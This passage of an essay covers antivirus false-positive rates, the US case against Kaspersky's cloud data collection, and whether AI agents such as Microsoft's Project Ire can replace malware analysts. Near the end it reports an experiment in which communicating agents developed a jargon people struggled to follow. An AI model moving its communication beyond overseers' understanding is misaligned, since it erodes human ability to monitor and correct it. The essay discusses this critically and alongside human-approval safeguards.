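| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 51% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 95 | about 10% |

Even at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, half of all alarms are wrong. Kaspersky used this rate and 1 in 100,000 for its ageing graph. Ponte and colleagues used a much looser rate, 1 in 100, for the detectors whose threshold they could adjust, including the winner and MalConv. Joyce and colleagues reported their detection rate at the same false-positive rate. That is reasonable for comparing models, but nobody could sell a product that wrongly flagged 10,000 files in a million.

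The table also makes the stricter settings look better than they are, because it assumes that the detector always catches 95 malicious files. A company lowers the false positive rate by requiring a higher score before the product raises an alarm, which means the product misses some malware. A second detection method can catch some of it. A list of known clean files can prevent some false alarms, and a cloud service can correct a mistake on every connected computer at once, whereas an offline product repeats it until the next update.

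Small tests are almost useless for measuring error rates this low. SE Labs found no real false positives among 50 popular applications in its Cylance test, but a product that wrongly blocked one application in every 100 would have about a 60% chance of making no mistakes in that test.

### Trust in whoever holds the data

The strongest argument against Kaspersky's arrangement is that customers who share data with KSN have to trust the company and any government with power over it.

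Uploading users' files to the company can cause problems even when the software works as intended. In 2014 Kaspersky's product copied an archive containing source code for US National Security Agency hacking tools from a home computer in the United States to the company's servers. The company confirmed the upload in October 2017. It said that the product had reacted to malware in the archive, that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered the files deleted, and that nobody outside the company had received them.

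US officials were more worried about what the Russian state could demand. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American intelligence agencies, wrote in *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users' Data to Russian Intelligence Collection* (September 2023) that Russian intelligence can get at US customers' data through Russian law and its ties with the company. It alleged that former intelligence officers on the company's staff, including its founder, share identifying customer data with serving officers. The one-page document gives no evidence for this.

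In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky software to U.S. customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers*, 2024). The bureau's *Final Determination* (2024) gives the department's reasons. The department wrote that the company can use KSN to collect a user's internet address, location, downloaded files, account names and some of the websites visited. The company decides what counts as suspicious and can change its criteria daily, so the department feared that someone could use those criteria to search computers for sensitive material. It also noted that antivirus software has full access to a computer and that an update could install something harmful.

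Kaspersky denied that it could deliberately obtain sensitive data about Americans. It told the department that its staff in Russia could see only aggregated data or data they could not link to a particular person. It had also moved the processing and storage of threat data from North American customers to Switzerland. The department replied that the company's leaders could change its internal rules at will and that employees in Russia could still access the systems. According to the department, the company did not dispute that it must comply with requests from Russia's security service, the FSB.

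Moving servers protects data from someone who needs physical access to the servers, but not from an employee with a password. The department therefore has a strong argument about what the company could be made to do. In the published part of its determination, the department concentrates on this argument and does not try to show that KSN was a poor detector. It stated outright that it was not concerned with whether the products are good at finding malware.

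An offline model would end the constant flow of data but remove only part of the need for trust, because it would still run with full access to the computer and need updates from its maker. According to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *BIS Prohibits Transactions With Kaspersky Lab in Its First Final ICTS Determination*, from 29 September 2024 Kaspersky Lab could neither send antivirus updates to American customers nor run KSN on their computers. Anyone who kept the software after that date had roughly the isolated product that Eugene Kaspersky had warned against in 2016.

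### What product tests can measure

Kaspersky also accused his rivals of avoiding independent tests, or of taking part only in carefully chosen ones and then misrepresenting the results. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing company, and MRG Effitas, a British one, had some evidence for this. For their *Product Comparative Real-World Protection Test* (2016), they tried to buy Cylance's product through dealers in Italy and Austria and found it "nearly impossible". They eventually got access through a third party and paid for the test themselves.

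This is a rare direct comparison of the two companies' products, but it is old. In February 2016 Kaspersky's product blocked 98% of 110 malware attacks and Cylance's 92%, a difference of about seven attacks. The gap was wider for exploits, which use a flaw in another program to run malicious code. Kaspersky's product protected the computer in 39 of 40 cases and Cylance's in 29. Some of these attacks ran only in memory, which leaves little to analyze for a model that examines files.

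A year later the order reversed. Barker (2017), in *Cylance outshines competition in AV testing stakes*, reported that Cylance had scored above 97% in a test by the German laboratory AV-TEST, while Kaspersky and four other established companies averaged 42%. The average does not show Kaspersky's own score. Such a large difference between the two tests probably comes more from how the testers set them up than from changes in the products. The AV-TEST result weakens the charge that Cylance always avoided outside testers, though not the complaint that it was selective.

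These scores do not show how much Kaspersky's analysts contribute. AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas let each product use all its defences, including web filters, signatures, behavioural detection and the cloud. If an analyst labelled a file in January, a model was trained on it in February and the product blocked a new variant in March, the test would count one blocked attack without separating the analyst's contribution from the model's. Comparing Kaspersky with Cylance does not help much either, because the products differed in many ways besides their use of analysts.

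A useful experiment would be to run two copies of the same product for several months. Both would receive automatic updates, but only one would get the rules, labels and corrections that analysts produced during that time. Only the company could do this, because outsiders cannot tell which updates came from people.

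## Whether AI can take over the analysts' work

The analysts' job has been to work out what an unfamiliar program is for. Since 2025, companies have also been trying to automate this work with agents. These are large language models, which produce text and computer code, that have been given a goal and software tools. Eugene Kaspersky has argued since 2016 that people will remain necessary, although his view of AI has changed considerably since then.

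### The dispute over the word "AI"

In his June 2016 post *Artificial Intelligence*, Kaspersky wrote that AI did not exist. When a journalist in South Korea kept asking him about AI in cybersecurity, he asked to skip the question because he saw no point in discussing something that did not exist. He suggested asking anyone who sold AI security products how many Nobel Prizes they expected to win. Machine learning did exist, but he called it "just computer algorithms".

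Kaspersky defined AI as a system that learns entirely by itself, makes its own decisions in completely new situations, has its own motivation and passes its intellectual advances on to its descendants. By this definition, a program that judged files better than any analyst would still not be AI if a person had to start it, so the definition doesn't settle whether software can do the analysts' work.

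Most people in the field use the term "AI" more broadly than Kaspersky does and count machine learning as a branch of it. Dan Butler of the security company VoodooShield made this objection in a comment under Kaspersky's September 2016 post on the AI bubble. He asked whether the decision trees Kaspersky had just praised were not also AI.

The company now agrees with Butler. Kaspersky's 2024 overview of its AI teams counts machine learning as AI and puts the company's use of it at nearly two decades. A later Kaspersky advertisement is titled *20+ years of expertise in AI cybersecurity*. Eugene Kaspersky wrote in his November 2026 column that the company had used technologies based on AI and machine learning for more than 20 years, and by that count it had been using AI for about a decade when he declared that AI did not exist.

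He still dislikes the Russian term for AI. In May 2026 he told *Ekspert* (2026), the magazine that later published the column, that the English word "intelligence" can also mean the gathering of information, while the Russian *intellekt* has only one meaning, which does not fit today's systems. He has consistently described AI as algorithms and mathematical models. This is true, but it does not limit what AI can do, since a program that outperformed every analyst would also consist of algorithms.

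### From "search engine" to "automation on steroids"

In June 2026 Kaspersky told the news site Gazeta.ru that AI was simply a search engine and could not come up with anything new. RT (2026), which quoted the interview, added that he had once made up a problem and given it to an AI, which found no answer because there was none on the internet. He said this was why the company still employed mathematicians with real intelligence. One failed problem is weak evidence, especially since RT's report identifies neither the problem nor the model. Six weeks before the Gazeta.ru interview, he had told Ekspert that he did not use neural networks himself.

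The AI that Kaspersky described in his column of 23 November 2026 is very different from a search engine. He wrote that an agent receives a goal and carries out a chain of actions by itself, using whatever tools people have connected to it. He called this "automation on steroids". It helps attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster, so they now rely more on numbers than on skill.

He also admitted that he had misjudged how fast AI-assisted attacks would grow. In 2025 he had predicted that they would increase over the next five years. The first reports of such attacks came a month later, and by his estimate the growth he had forecast took less than two years. Three weeks before the column, CNews reported that his company had analysed an AI-automated attack on educational organisations in Latin America and Africa.

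Kaspersky also withdrew his opinion that language models pose no danger by themselves. He had argued that an AI that cannot press the red button will not press it. That is still strictly true, but he had underestimated how readily people would give models access to buttons. He now advises treating language models as untrusted and outside data as potentially harmful, isolating components, and requiring a person to confirm any irreversible action beforehand.

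### Whether AI can devise anything new

On the day the column appeared, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The conjecture concerns two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Large tables have a shortcut for calculating the determinant, but the proofs establish that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The question had been open since the late 1970s.

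No search engine could have found these proofs, because nobody had written them, so "cannot devise anything new" is false as a general statement about AI. Kaspersky made the remark before the autumn's results, and some mathematicians agreed with him. Boris Kashin, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told *Argumenty i Fakty* (2026) in September that AI could not find new mathematical ideas by itself. In December another Russian mathematician, Sergei Nikolenko, told Vesti (2026) that mathematics was undergoing a revolution and that people were no longer the ones who proved theorems. The change is especially awkward for Kaspersky because he had used mathematicians as his example of people the company could not do without.

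This does not mean that AI can also replace malware analysts. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument. An AI can try any number of wrong arguments if a checker reliably identifies a correct one. РБК's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that researchers cannot always understand the AI's proofs but can at least use a checker to confirm that a proof is correct.

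Malware analysis has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* states that malware classification lacks a "computable validator", so only expert review can settle whether a verdict is right. A help desk and a thief, for example, might use the same code to control a computer remotely. Malware authors also rewrite their programs to mislead whoever examines them, a problem that doesn't arise when checking a proof.

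In another respect, malware analysis is easier than mathematics. Many of the files left for analysts probably only require someone to recognise familiar techniques in an unfamiliar program. An AI that could not devise anything new might still handle those files. Tests on actual malware are therefore more informative than mathematical results, whichever side one takes.

### How Project Ire examines a file

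The best-documented test involves Project Ire, a prototype agent that Microsoft announced on 5 August 2025. Unlike Astraea, it gets no information about where a file came from or what it is for, and has to decide from the file alone whether it is malicious.

Project Ire first uses ordinary analysis tools to identify the file's type, its structure and the parts worth a closer look. It then reconstructs the control flow graph, a map of which pieces of code can run after which. A language model works through the program one function at a time, using other tools such as sandboxes and decompilers, which turn machine code back into something closer to what a programmer wrote.

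The model summarises each important function and adds the result to a "chain of evidence", a log that people can inspect later. Before the system gives its verdict, a validator compares the claims in the draft report with this log and with statements written by Microsoft's malware experts. The validator can catch unsupported claims but cannot confirm that the final verdict is correct.

One of Microsoft's examples is a program that shuts down antivirus software. Project Ire found a function that listed the names of security programs, including Kaspersky's "avp.exe", and another that terminated any running program with a matching name. It correctly concluded that the file was malicious, but it mistook a different function for a defence against analysis. The validator marked that claim as unsupported, and Microsoft later fixed the problem by updating the decompiler's rules.

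Working in stages seems to help. Axios' *Microsoft unveils AI agent that can autonomously detect malware* (2025) explains that the model then doesn't have to reason about everything at once. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026), a survey of similar agents, describes LAMD, a system that extracts the key context, reasons about the code in tiers, and detects malware more accurately than a language model alone.

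### Results on the hardest files

Microsoft reported that in a test on Windows drivers, 98% of the drivers Project Ire flagged were malicious (a precision of 0.98), and it flagged 83% of all the malicious drivers in the set (a recall of 0.83). The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use and the clean ones from Windows Update, so the language models may have seen descriptions of some of them in training.

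The other test is much closer to an analyst's job. It used nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify and that were waiting for experts to review them. All of them were newer than the language models' training data. Precision was 0.89 and recall only 0.26. Microsoft also gave a false positive rate of 4%, which implies roughly 800 clean files for every 1,000 malicious ones:

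| | Flagged as malicious | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 malicious files | 260 | 740 |
| About 800 clean files | 32 | About 770 |

Project Ire was usually right when it flagged a file, but almost half of the files it didn't flag were malicious, so analysts would still have to examine about 1,500 of the 1,800 files. They would probably also have to check the 292 flagged files before Microsoft blocked them automatically, because 32 were harmless. The log should make those checks quicker.

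The agent, working alone, identified only a quarter of the malware, which supports Kaspersky's view that people were still necessary in 2025. But every other automatic method had failed on these files. Microsoft did not publish a score for human analysts on the same files, so the test does not show how far behind them the agent was.

Project Ire also handled at least one case of the kind Kaspersky reserves for his best people. It was the first reverse engineer at Microsoft, "human or machine", to produce evidence strong enough to justify automatically blocking a particular piece of malware from an advanced, long-running attack campaign.

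The recall figure is probably out of date, because language models have improved greatly since August 2025, but Microsoft has not published a newer one. A year later, Microsoft's project page, *Project Ire*, mentioned several such blocking cases but gave only the early driver results. It said the system "will ship" in Microsoft's antivirus as Binary Analyzer. *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Microsoft also launched a new system of security agents and its first AI model made for cybersecurity.

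### The alerts that Kaspersky's AI closes

Kaspersky's figures on how much of its analysts' work AI does come from its managed service and cover alerts, not files. According to Kaspersky's *Anatomy of a Cyber World* (2026), the service generated about 400,000 alerts in 2025. AI resolved more than 95,000 of them, nearly 24%, and analysts handled the other 300,000 or so. The analysts dismissed about 87% of those as requiring no action, looked further into about 39,000, and reported about 21,000 incidents to customers.

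AI's contribution has not obviously grown. Kaspersky says its AI Analyst, which filters out false alarms, had already closed over 100,000 alerts in 2023. The two totals may not be strictly comparable, and the company may prefer to let its software dismiss only the clearest cases.

Analysts still did much routine work in 2025, including examining roughly 260,000 alerts that led nowhere. If software could have recognised all of these reliably, it would have handled almost 90% of the alerts instead of 24%. It is doubtful that it could have, since an alert may look pointless only after an analyst has examined it. Still, most of the analysts' decisions were dismissals, not the complex investigations that Kaspersky emphasises when he explains why he needs people.

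Kaspersky's brochure *The Human AI Partnership in Cyber Defense* says AI will not replace analysts "any time soon", because full automation would require machines to transfer abstract ideas from one situation to another. Kaspersky has a commercial reason to take this view, since it sells its analysts' services. Its competitor Sophos similarly promises that analysts stay in control while two AI agents do the early sorting and investigation of alerts.

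### Hard cases, better models and responsibility

The HuMachine argument combines three reasons for employing people: they solve cases the software cannot, they improve the software, and someone has to answer for its decisions. Progress in AI affects each reason differently.

Solving hard cases is the least secure part of the analysts' work. They keep it only as long as they do it better than the available software, and that can change with each new model. Kaspersky's figure of three files in every 10,000 needing an analyst comes from a 2019 illustration that predates these agents. An agent with Project Ire's recall would identify about a quarter of those files.

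Improving the models is harder to hand over to AI, because somebody has to know when they are wrong. Project Ire's validator relies on statements from experts, and the correct answers for the 4,000 hard files presumably came from experts too. Without those answers, Microsoft would not have known that its agent had missed three quarters of the malware. If the company trained the next agent only on this one's verdicts, the new agent would learn to classify the missed files as clean. AI may eventually do much of this work, but someone would still need a way to check the results without relying on the same model. The mathematicians Kaspersky mentioned in June 2026 do this kind of work, since they build models rather than take apart suspicious files.

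Even if an AI agent made fewer mistakes than any analyst, a customer whose computers stopped working would still want a person or a company to take responsibility, explain what had happened and fix it. A person doesn't have to approve each verdict for the company to be accountable. Kaspersky's software already classifies almost all files without human review, and the company is still accountable for the results.

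His advice about irreversible actions is a sensible guide to where a person is needed. Software can decide alone to quarantine a document, because it can restore the document if it was wrong. A person is needed for decisions to wipe a server or shut down a factory, because the harm from a mistake is harder to undo.

Waiting for a person also gives an attack more time. Microsoft (2026) wrote in its annual security report that AI had compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes". Kaspersky's managed service took an average of 42 minutes to report a high-severity incident in 2025, down from 54 the year before. An automated attack could do a lot of damage in that time if every countermeasure had to wait for approval.

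The person also has to understand what they are approving. In his November column, Kaspersky described an experiment by the company Emergence AI in which agents that communicated with each other for a long time developed a jargon that they understood but people struggled to follow. He asked how anyone could control what they did not understand. A readable log like Project Ire's partly addresses this problem if the analyst has time to read it. Microsoft built Project Ire partly because its analysts were overloaded and prone to mistakes, and an overloaded analyst may approve whatever the agent recommends.
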